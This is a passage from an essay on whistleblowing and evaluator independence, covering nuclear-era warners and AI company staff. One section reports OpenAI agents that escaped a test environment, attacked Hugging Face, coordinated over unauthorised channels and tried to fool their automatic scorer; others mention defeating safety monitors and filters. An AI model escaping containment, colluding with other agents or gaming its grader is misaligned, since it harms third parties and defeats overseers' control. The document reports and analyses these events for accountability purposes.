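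In July 1970 the *Washington Post* reported that Livermore had transferred eleven of the twelve people on Tamplin's staff. "I guess you can't be a group leader if you don't have a group," Tamplin told the paper. Gofman lost two of his twelve but did not consider this a reprisal, because other offices had lost as many. The laboratory blamed budget cuts and said that seven of Tamplin's staff had moved by mutual agreement. Walker concludes that the cut to Tamplin's staff was retaliatory, though he could not establish whether the AEC commissioners had ordered it. His conclusion is persuasive because he was the official historian of the agency that took over the AEC's regulatory work, and he thinks poorly of the two men's estimates.

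The AEC later threatened to withdraw $250,000 from Gofman's cancer research, according to The Nation's *John Gofman's Nuclear Courage*. He sought replacement funding from the National Cancer Institute, failed to get it, and resigned. The Los Angeles Times obituary *John Gofman, 88; physicist warned about radiation risks* reports that both men eventually lost their posts at the laboratory. In Hohfeld's terms, they had a liberty to warn the public, since they needed no permission to speak, but no effective claim against the people who controlled their budgets.

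### What the academy found

The dispute led the government to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a review. The academy published it in November 1972 as *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation*. The committee estimated that exposure to 5 rem per person every 30 years could cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year in the United States, most likely about 6,000.

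Gofman and Tamplin had estimated cancer cases, while the academy's range was for deaths. If about half of all cancers were fatal, their original 16,000 cases would mean 8,000 deaths, well within that range, and 32,000 cases would mean 16,000 deaths, slightly above it. So they were not cranks, at least by the standards of 1972. But the committee had also assumed that harm is proportional to dose. Calabrese, who criticises that assumption, notes that expert bodies a decade later put the risk about ten times lower than Gofman and Tamplin had.

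The committee expected people to receive no more than a few thousandths of a rem a year from all artificial sources except medicine, far less than the limit. At two thousandths of a rem, its method gives about 70 deaths a year instead of 6,000. The committee judged the existing limit unnecessarily high because the country could have the benefits of nuclear technology with much lower exposures.

In June 1971 the AEC proposed design targets for nuclear plants that in effect cut the permitted public dose a hundredfold. Officials denied that they were responding to Gofman and Tamplin, but Walker doubts that they would have defied Congress's atomic energy committee and much of the industry without such pressure. The two scientists were right that the limit was too high, but they frightened people with a cancer toll higher than any actual plan would have produced. A fair hearing would have separated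 these claims. Taking away Tamplin's staff made that harder, because it gave people who already distrusted the AEC a good reason to disbelieve its reply.

### Three groups of outside researchers

Researchers who study AI from outside the companies depend on others to different degrees. The table shows the usual arrangements, which vary by country and contract.

| | Academics | Independent evaluators | Staff of government AI institutes |
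|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Universities, public grants, charities and sometimes AI companies | Mostly donors, though some charge the companies | Taxpayers |
| Who grants access to models | Nobody, if anyone can download the model; otherwise the company | The company | The company, usually by voluntary agreement |
| Who may review or delay publication | Journals; a company only if it supplied money or private access | The company, if the contract says so | The company, senior officials and ministers |
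| What an unwelcome finding can cost | Funding, or an account with the company | The next invitation | The company's cooperation, or the writer's career |

Academics who work from published evidence have the most freedom to speak publicly. In September 2026 a group of researchers from universities and AI companies published a joint warning that the pace of AI development could become uncontrollable. Joint warnings bring together people who can speak without an employer's permission and people who know what is happening inside a company. But joint authorship doesn't make confidential evidence public, so a professor may have to take a company colleague's word for some of it. Readers are entitled to know whether any company reviewed the text.

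Independent evaluators see more but also depend more on the company's goodwill. When METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it told readers that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public account. In the same year Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, even for use inside the company. To its credit, Anthropic published this advice in its own report on the model. It released a later version, which it said behaved better. But readers couldn't tell whether Apollo would have been free to publish the advice if Anthropic had wanted to keep it private.

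### The Hugging Face investigation

The most closely documented test of an evaluator's independence began with an attack in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not know for about a week that its agents were responsible. It then asked METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, to analyse what the agents had done, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

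Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they published the terms on which they worked:

- **Payment.** METR took no money from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000.
- **Scope.** OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why, including one that OpenAI had asked for. They excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repetition.
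- **Publication.** The investigators could describe the scope and general terms of their work. Beyond that, OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public.
- **Redactions.** The investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions without the text saying so. They stated that it had not.

Free computing is a smaller conflict of interest than a fee, because the investigators could use it only for the investigation. The limits on scope matter more. OpenAI says that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and that they compromised more of its systems after 13 July, but nobody from outside examined those events. The investigators also did not check OpenAI's own report, which they did not see before publication. Forlini notes that the report left out the exact instructions OpenAI's researchers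 had given the agents.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already described the access it thinks such an investigation needs. OpenAI provided much of that access.

| What METR says investigators need | What they got |
|---|---|
| The use of every model involved | One of the two main models, but not the unreleased one that led the attack |
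| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 records, covering most of the relevant agents |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, since the origin of the behaviour was outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI said that it had also locked its own researchers out of the unreleased model. It had originally planned a single two-day visit and selected about 285 records for it. After the investigators complained in their drafts that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them nearly 1,200 records, chosen by a simpler and broader search. The extra access substantially changed their report. OpenAI could have stopped after the first visit if it had wanted only a favourable summary.

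The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators also found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This corrected the popular belief that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test, which they already had a way to produce.

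OpenAI's clearest restriction on the text was on quoting the reasoning that the agents write out as they work. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of it. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. Readers can't check the paraphrases against the originals, but this loss seems tolerable because the investigators marked each paraphrase.

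More worryingly, Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and it was honest of them to tell readers. But OpenAI didn't need to threaten anyone to have this influence, because the evaluators knew they would need another invitation, from OpenAI or from a rival that was watching.

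A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the report's copy on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI rather than the investigators. The commenter wanted a neutral body to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and thought the law should require this after serious incidents if companies would not volunteer it. An airline can't decide which days before a crash the board may examine. But as of the summer of 2026, Congress had set up no such board for AI, and without OpenAI's invitation the public would have had only the companies' own accounts.

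The case also does not show whether OpenAI would let an evaluator publish a finding that nobody else outside the company knew about, which is when a right to publish matters most. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, before any outside investigator arrived, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret by refusing to let METR publish.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company for an extended period. On a smaller scale, David Rein of METR had already spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new weaknesses (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*).

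An evaluator who is at the company every week might notice a danger before it causes an incident. OpenAI admitted that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response to the July attack, and someone whose only job was to look for such signals might have raised the alarm. The evaluator would also know what normal work looks like, while investigators who come for two days have to guess.

An evaluator who works inside an AI company might come to share its outlook. She eats lunch with its staff, relies on them for explanations and may hope to work there one day. The US nuclear regulator faces the same problem with the inspectors it stations at power plants, so it moves them to other plants after some years. But a government agency employs and pays those inspectors. A company's pledge to host evaluators means much less if the company chooses them, can send them home and decides what they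 may publish. Those evaluators would know nearly as much as insiders but have little more freedom to tell the public.

### Government testers

Researchers at government institutes don't need a company's money. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested non-public versions of the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI use to block dangerous requests. According to Charnock and colleagues, the testers found ways around them, and the companies used the results to strengthen the filters. A private report was enough in this case because the companies wanted to fix the flaws and describing them publicly too early would have helped attackers.

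It is less likely to be enough if the finding is that a company should not release its next model, because the company and the government may both disagree. Britain's institute belongs to the department that also promotes the country's AI industry, and the American centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which has a similar interest in American business. The AEC also combined promotion and safety, but Gofman and Tamplin worked for a university rather than directly for the government. A civil servant who publicly contradicts a minister usually breaks the rules of her job, even if the law protects her when she reports a danger internally.

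Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how technical staff could object if the US government built very advanced AI itself. She proposes a dissent channel that must resolve complaints, not merely record them. A representative would speak for each dissenter to keep them anonymous. She also suggests protecting staff who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, even if they can't show a "substantial and specific danger". An AI institute could adopt the same channel now. But complaints would go no further than officials, so the channel can't help if those officials are the ones reassuring the public.

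It would be better if the institute's director could publish a summary of safety findings without a minister's approval, as Britain's national statisticians do with unemployment figures, which are sometimes unwelcome to ministers. Ministers could still disagree with the findings. The American agencies that received the academy's 1972 review on radiation released it with a notice that publication meant neither acceptance nor rejection of its contents. Classified details would have to stay secret, but the fact that a model failed a safety test is seldom classified.

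### Should evaluators have a right to publish a warning?

Companies have sound reasons to read a report before the public does. It may describe a security flaw they haven't yet fixed, and publishing such details risks the unilateralist's curse. Charnock and colleagues add that details of safeguards could help a misaligned model evade them, and that figures on how a company uses its computers could reveal its research strategy to rivals. They recommend that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details privately to regulators and trusted outsiders.

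These are reasons to remove details, but as with an insider's secrets, they don't justify blocking the warning. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish how it works. Evaluators could keep a method secret for the same period while immediately warning people that the flaw exists.

The objection about loss of access is harder to answer, since no company has to let evaluators in. Suppose evaluators find a serious danger at each of ten companies, and four of the companies use a veto to block the report. The public hears of six dangers. If evaluators instead have a right to publish, and two of those four companies stop admitting them as a result, the public hears of eight dangers and can see which two companies refused. But if three of the companies that would not have used a veto also stop admitting evaluators because of the new terms, the public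 hears of only five. In both cases, the companies that refuse also lose private advice that might have led them to fix the problem.

So the right could backfire if one evaluator demanded it alone, since companies could turn to a more obliging rival. That risk is much smaller if the leading evaluators all insist on the same terms, or if a law requires companies to admit them. Reasonable terms would be:

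- The company sees the draft and has two weeks to ask for changes.
- It may remove details that would help an attacker or a competitor, but not the conclusion, or the evaluator's view of how serious the danger is.
- The evaluator may tell readers that the company removed something, and whether it mattered.
- If they disagree about a detail, an independent person whom both have accepted in advance decides within days.
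- The company may not end the evaluator's access early, or refuse to renew it, because of what she published.

METR's agreement with OpenAI already contained most of the third term. The last term is the hardest to enforce, because a company can always find another reason not to renew, just as Livermore found budgetary reasons to move Tamplin's staff. Fixing the contract's length at two or three years would help, and so would a rule that someone other than the company chooses the next evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI could write both provisions into the contracts for their embedded evaluators. Since they made their pledges in the same month, neither would have to accept stricter terms than its main rival.

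## How employees of commercial firms differ from other warners

An employee of a commercial firm works every day with models and records that an outside evaluator has to negotiate to see. But the company pays her, holds much of her savings and has usually made her promise to keep its secrets. The table compares her typical position with those of other warners.

| | Company insider | Outside researcher | Frontline practitioner | Professional body |
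|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Unreleased models, test results and plans | Published work, and what companies let her see | The people harmed | Members' experience and published evidence |
| Dependence | One company, for salary and savings | Funders, and companies for access | An employer, and often a licensing authority | Members, sponsors and sometimes government |
| Contractual silence | On secrets for many years, and sometimes on criticism | Only in return for private access | Mostly on patients or pupils | Seldom any |
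| Motives that hearers suspect | Publicity for the company, a grudge, a new career | Fame and grants | Protecting jobs | Protecting members' incomes |
| Professional body behind her | None that can do much for her | Her university, perhaps | Often a union or association | Not applicable |

Some of what only insiders know is about a company's staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Goldman in August 2024 that nearly half the staff who once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within months (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024). Outsiders could have noticed some of the departures, but they would have struggled to work out the share because they didn't know who had been doing that work.

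An insider also has a harder time finding another job than a nurse, who can take her licence to another hospital. Only a few companies build frontier models, and their staff know one another. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, argue that this makes speaking out socially damaging. They also cite OpenAI's Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few employees can expect that much, but one who becomes known for criticising her employer gives up the chance of unusually high pay.

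Stuart Horner could denounce civil defence planning knowing that the British Medical Association had endorsed a report on the subject. Employees of AI companies have no comparable body to rely on, so they have to find colleagues who agree with them, and those colleagues face the same risks.

### How contracts and shares discourage speech

A new employee normally signs a confidentiality agreement, which covers information the company hasn't made public and continues after she leaves. Its limits are often vague. If she tells a reporter that the company rushed its safety tests, she may have revealed how long the tests took, and she can't be sure whether this is confidential until a court decides. Asking the company's lawyers would reveal what she planned to say.

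The staff who published the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024 said that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted how few details they gave.

A former employee who has signed only a confidentiality agreement may call the company reckless, as long as she reveals no secrets. A non-disparagement agreement forbids such criticism, even if everything she says has already appeared in the newspapers.

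Employees who speak out can also lose shares. AI companies pay much of their staff's income in shares or similar rights, which usually become the employee's property ("vest") in instalments. Suppose a researcher receives $1.6 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If the company dismisses her after one year for speaking out, she keeps $400,000 and loses $1.2 million. After four years she should have none of these shares left to lose, because vested shares are pay she has already earned.

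Shares in a private company are hard to sell because they don't trade on a stock exchange. Employees have to wait for occasional sales that the company arranges. If the company can exclude an employee from those sales, she may own shares worth more than her house and be unable to sell them.

OpenAI used both employees' shares and the right to sell them as leverage in its exit agreements. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. Piper also wrote that even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. The programmer Simon Willison quoted these passages on his blog.

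This last rule kept the public from knowing how to interpret the silence of former staff. William Saunders had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people. He resigned in February 2024, and when people asked why, he answered "no comment". Former employees may say this because they have no complaints or because their contracts forbid them to complain. If outsiders had known about the agreements, they would at least have known not to treat such silence as reassurance.

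OpenAI usually gave departing employees 60 days to sign, but Piper's second report described cases in which they had only seven. One former employee declined to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him he couldn't take part in future sales unless he signed.

In *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, Getahun writes that Altman responded to the first report by saying that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. In the fuller statement quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he conceded that the company should never have had such a provision in its documents. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* then reported that leaked documents with such terms carried the signatures of Altman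 and other senior executives. The signatures don't prove that he knew, since executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely, but they make it hard to blame the terms on a junior lawyer.

Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, the threat could still have deterred former employees from criticising the company. Suppose a former employee has $2 million in vested equity and thinks there is a 10% chance that criticising the company would cost her all of it. Her expected loss from speaking to a newspaper is $200,000, which could be enough to keep her quiet. If every former employee stays quiet for this reason, the company has no occasion to carry out the threat.

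### Kokotajlo's choice

Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly when it came close to building AI as capable as people. By not signing the company's exit agreement, he risked equity worth nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so he could criticise the company but not disclose its secrets.

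Kokotajlo discussed the decision on an internet forum whose readers care about AI risk. One reader offered to try to raise money to replace part of what he had given up, to set a precedent for others. Another asked whether he could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. He couldn't have known then that Vox was about to publish the terms, or that he would get to keep the equity.

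Within days of Piper's reports, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. The confidentiality agreements remained in force.

The outcome was good for former staff, but it depended on someone leaking the documents. Any who had signed because they couldn't afford to lose the money had already kept quiet for months or years while the company made decisions they might have criticised.

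### What company policies promise

OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024. It lets staff report problems to managers, to the legal department or through an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and recognises their right to go to government agencies. Anthropic's safety policy of the same month gave staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy and promised that the company would not use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic had reason to be explicit because one of its founders had admitted that July that some past exit agreements were unclear about whether former employees could mention their non-disparagement terms. The founder also said that the company would not enforce those terms against people with safety concerns.

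Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement helps an employee warn the public more than a hotline does, because a hotline sends her concern back to the company. But neither company's policy lets her decide for herself to give confidential information to a newspaper. A policy also gives her little immunity, in Hohfeld's sense, because the company can usually rewrite it without her consent.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the safety practices of seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. An unpublished policy may still protect people, but outsiders can't check whether it covers contractors or former staff, or whether the person who receives a complaint reports to the executive it is about. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to have an internal channel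 for anonymous reports.

An internal report is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. Most companies scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk, while Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, who could check whether managers had dealt with a complaint.

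These scores rate documents, and a company may do more than it has written down. Some companies have also revised their policies since. But the newness of the technology can't fully explain the low scores. A company can appoint an independent person to hear complaints without discovering anything new about how to control AI. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve made on each point of governance would have scored 75%, whereas the median was 20%.

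### Three engineers leave General Electric

The closest precedent for technology company employees warning against their employer's main product comes from nuclear power. On 2 February 1976, Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh resigned from General Electric, which designed and sold reactors, and told the press why. Minor had been responsible for designing safety and control systems. Hubbard had designed control rooms, and Bridenbaugh had led an industry group that reviewed reactor containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident.

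Minor wrote in his resignation letter that reactors and nuclear weapons were "a serious danger to the future of all life on this planet", according to Time's *The San Jose Three*. He had believed that engineers like him had built in "overkill", but he said that a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama the previous March had shaken him. A worker looking for air leaks with a candle had set fire to insulation around electric cables, and the fire disabled many safety systems. Bridenbaugh worried that the designers of GE's Mark I containment hadn't allowed for the violent forces that escaping steam and water could put on it. All three men were also upset by American plans to sell reactors to Israel, Egypt and South Africa, and by India's test of an atomic bomb.

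The engineers said they had told their superiors about their doubts. A GE spokesman insisted that they had never mentioned "any broad concern about their work or about nuclear power". Both accounts could be true, because an engineer may send his manager many memos about valves and cables without ever writing that the company should stop selling reactors.

Time reported that nobody doubted the men's sincerity, but that they had offered no new arguments at their press conference. They also announced that they would campaign for a measure on California's June ballot to restrict new reactors, so some scientists suspected that the timing was political. All three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a California group that taught reverence for life, and another member had helped them plan the announcement. Bridenbaugh admitted that the group's classes might have "sensitized" them to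 nuclear dangers.

Three friends from the same discussion group are more likely to share a mistake than three strangers, so their agreement is weaker evidence. But the group can't have invented their technical knowledge, and a safety system can be unsafe even if someone examines it for a bad reason.

Congress took the warning seriously enough to hold hearings, which the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy conducted from 18 February to 4 March 1976. The published record, *Investigation of charges relating to nuclear reactor safety* (1976), runs to two volumes and 1,797 pages. The three men testified along with Robert Pollard, an engineer who had just resigned from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The chairman, Senator John Pastore, had been a leading promoter of nuclear power for two decades, as the consumer campaigner Nader pointed out before the hearings in *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*.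 Testifying gave the three a chance to be more specific than they had been at their press conference.

The regulator's independent panel of safety advisers told Congress that the issues were "for the most part" not new to it. When the committee asked what this qualification meant, the panel's chairman, Moeller (1976), in *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony*, listed six that were:

- sudden movement of the pedestal that supports the reactor;
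- heat shock to the concrete of that pedestal;
- whether fighting a fire near stored fresh fuel could set off a chain reaction;
- whether the simulators used to train operators needed updating;
- whether all control rooms should have the same layout, to reduce human error; and
- recent tests of how evenly emergency cooling water sprays over the reactor core.

The regulator's staff had already considered the first four and decided they weren't a problem, so they hadn't told the panel about them. The panel had looked at the layout of many control rooms but had never specifically considered making them all alike. On the cooling tests, the staff saw no significant danger, though GE was still studying its oldest reactors.

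Moeller wrote that the public could have confidence in the staff's dedication and the quality of their reviews. He also acknowledged that some staff liked to have a solution nearly ready before they reported a problem, which could affect when they reported it. Someone at the hearings had claimed that the panel's members were "appalled" in 1970 by the electrical systems at the Indian Point 2 plant, near New York. Moeller checked the minutes and didn't find the word, but he confirmed that the members had been dissatisfied with the design and that the owner had later changed it.

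Telling Congress that most of the issues were familiar was a reasonable answer to the charge that nobody had noticed them, but a weaker answer to the charge that nobody had fixed them. California's voters rejected the ballot measure by about two to one that June.

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. More than a hundred alarms went off within minutes. The operators wrongly concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. A presidential commission blamed poor training and badly designed control rooms, among other things, and found that the operators' training simulator could not reproduce what they faced that morning.

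Simulators and control rooms were two of the six issues on Moeller's list, so the accident greatly improved the engineers' reputation. This was particularly true on human error, which Hubbard knew about from designing control rooms. They had already set up a consulting firm, which went on to advise state governments, federal agencies and foreign countries. It had also advised the makers of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant. The film opened twelve days before the accident, and many viewers must have thought the engineers had foreseen it.

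The Three Mile Island accident did not test Bridenbaugh's worry about the Mark I, because another company had built that reactor to a different design. It also did not show that reactors endangered all life on Earth. The containment mostly held, and later studies have found little or no effect on public health, as defenders of the industry had predicted. Reporters sought out Bridenbaugh again in 2011, when reactors with Mark I containments failed at Fukushima in Japan. He told ABC News that he thought the owners had eventually dealt with the flaws that worried him in 1976. The engineers' specific criticisms have held up much better than their general claim about the danger to life on Earth.

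### What happened to thirty whistleblowers

The GE engineers resigned and found new work, which may be a better outcome than most whistleblowers get. Beri and Baker studied what usually happens to whistleblowers, to help governments design an office to receive reports about AI. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They spent one and a half to three hours on each case, recording 58 facts from news reports, interviews and academic work.

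Of the 30 whistleblowers, 17 certainly suffered retaliation and the sources are unclear about three more, which puts the share between 57% and 67%. Employers unjustly dismissed between 20% and 30%, and four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half and helped those of between 17% and 30%.

Only four of the 30 tried to stay anonymous, and two of them later lost their anonymity. Half of the 30 made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. Two of the 30 didn't work for the organisation they accused, so they presumably had no internal channel to try. Without those two, 13 of 28 still started outside, contrary to De George's rule that an employee should first try every channel inside the company. "Outside" includes regulators and lawyers as well as journalists, so many of these people weren't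 warning the public.

Beri and Baker admit that their sample favours famous cases. Journalists prefer stories about people they can name, so anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous, and their true share is probably well above 13%. The figure for retaliation may be too high, because dismissal often makes a dull complaint newsworthy. The lists also leave out people who reported a problem without any effect and people who never reported one, among whom fear of retaliation may be most common.

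The sample is also small. With thirty cases, the margin of error on the retaliation figure would be about 18 percentage points either way, even if the lists were representative. The study is good evidence that retaliation against well-known whistleblowers is common, but an AI researcher can't use it to estimate her own risk. The finding that whistleblowers move from internal to external reports is more reliable, because Beri and Baker cite earlier research that found the same pattern without the bias towards famous cases.

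### Whom does the public trust?

Surveys mostly cover occupations or institutions, not people who contradict their employers. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 78% of Americans rated the honesty and ethics of nurses highly, compared with 60% for engineers, 56% for doctors and 12% for business executives. These ratings concern character in general, not knowledge of subjects such as machine learning.

For its 2024 Trust Barometer, the public relations firm Edelman asked people in 28 countries whom they trusted to tell the truth about new technologies. About 74% trusted scientists, 66% trusted companies' technical experts and around half trusted chief executives. Companies' technical experts therefore start with less trust than scientists but much more than the executives who usually speak for them. The share who trusted "someone like me" was the same as for scientists, so these figures are not a reliable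 measure of expertise.

Surveys about AI show a similar preference for academics. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 about who should develop AI. Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, and slightly fewer had that much in technology companies. By 2025, 59% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. This distrust could help an insider who criticises her company, or harm her if people see her as part of it.

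None of these surveys asked about professional bodies. The ratings of doctors and engineers suggest that the public would start with some goodwill toward their associations, but it may not feel the same way about software developers.

A 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams comes closer to the insider's situation. Students read a newspaper interview with either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that courts should be more lenient, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued that they should be stricter. People apparently give extra weight to statements against the speaker's interests. Whether they would do so for an AI researcher's warning depends on whether they think it goes against her interests, and many people don't think it does.

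### What a financial stake shows

An employee who owns shares in an AI company seems to lose money if people believe her warning, since her shares may fall if regulators delay the next model. On this view, her stake is a reason to believe her, just as Kokotajlo's willingness to lose most of his family's wealth is strong evidence that he meant what he said.

Sceptics argue that warnings can benefit a company, because talk of all-powerful AI may attract investors. Strict rules can also hurt small rivals more than a rich company. Even if the company doesn't benefit, a warner can benefit personally through fame, a book or a job at a non-profit. Kokotajlo later founded an organisation that publishes forecasts about AI, and the GE engineers made a living as consultants on the industry they had left.

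Whether an employee's shares make her warning more or less credible depends on what she says. A warning that her company's model leaks customers' data can only hurt the company. A warning that AI may end the world could hurt the company or advertise it, so holding shares is weak evidence either way. A warning that the company knows its tests don't work and is releasing the model anyway is much harder to explain as publicity, because it gives customers a reason to leave and regulators a reason to investigate. The possible reward of a new career is also less suspicious if it was unlikely at the time. Kokotajlo, for example, had been promised nothing to match what he stood to lose.

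A penalty for speaking makes each warning more convincing, but it also reduces the number of warnings. Suppose a company has 100 employees, of whom 20 are seriously worried. If speaking out means losing a fortune, perhaps four of the worried employees speak, along with one who isn't worried but has a grudge. Four of the five warnings are sincere, but the public doesn't hear from the other 16 worried employees. If speaking is safe, perhaps 16 of the worried employees speak, along with eight of the 80 who aren't worried. Only two thirds of the warnings are then sincere, but the public hears from most of the worried employees.

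The second situation is better as long as listeners have some other way to judge the warnings. A warner can help by disclosing what shares she holds, whether she has signed a non-disparagement agreement and what job she is moving to. Sincere warnings may still be wrong, so their claims also need checking. Time had accepted that the GE engineers were sincere, but Moeller's panel still had to go through their claims one by one, which it could do because it had access to the plans, the minutes and the staff who had assessed the problems.

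## Warnings by AI company staff since 2024, and how they were received

The General Electric engineers had named particular parts and procedures, so Congress could have their claims checked one at a time. AI company staff have seldom been so specific in public. Most have signed confidentiality agreements, and many are worried about systems that nobody has built yet. It therefore matters a lot how much of each warning is new fact and how much is the speaker's judgement.

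In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, though Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had leaked. In May, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making AI systems act as people intend ("alignment"), resigned and complained in public, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

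### The 2024 letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former AI company staff, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven gave their names, but of the five who still worked at either company, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind did so. This is what one would expect if staff feared retaliation, as the signatories said some of them did, though people can have many other reasons for staying anonymous. The prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio endorsed the letter.

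The signatories disclosed nothing about any particular model. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems, have only weak obligations to tell governments and have none to tell anyone else. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with pay that a person has already earned.
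2. It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Suppose a researcher knows from an internal test that a new model can help people make a dangerous virus, and her managers plan to release it anyway. The third principle would allow her to tell a newspaper that the company is careless, but she would need the fourth principle to reveal the test result, which the company would call confidential.

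Under the fourth principle, staff should remain free to go to the public until there is an adequate anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent organisation. The signatories accepted that once this process exists, staff should use it first. De George also wanted employees to try internal channels first, but the signatories put more of the burden on the company, which can't complain that staff bypassed channels it hasn't built.

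The letter does not say who decides whether a process is adequate or how long it may take before it counts as having failed. A company could call any hotline adequate, and an employee could give up on a good one after a week. An outside arbiter or a deadline would have helped.

| Principle | What companies have done |
|---|---|
| 1. No ban on criticism | OpenAI dropped most of its non-disparagement terms and its threat to vested shares. Anthropic promised not to use such terms to discourage public safety concerns. |
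| 2. Anonymous process | OpenAI and Anthropic have internal channels, and California requires them of the largest developers. Apparently none leads to an independent expert organisation. |
| 3. Open criticism | Some staff now criticise their employers publicly, but mostly because the employers tolerate it. |
| 4. Confidential information as a last resort | Apparently no company has adopted this. |

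OpenAI began releasing former staff from their exit terms in May 2024, before the letter appeared, so the letter can't have caused that change. Because the independent organisation is still missing, no adequate process exists yet by the signatories' own standard. Under the fourth principle, staff would therefore still be free to go to the public first, though the companies would presumably disagree.

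### Leaving with a statement

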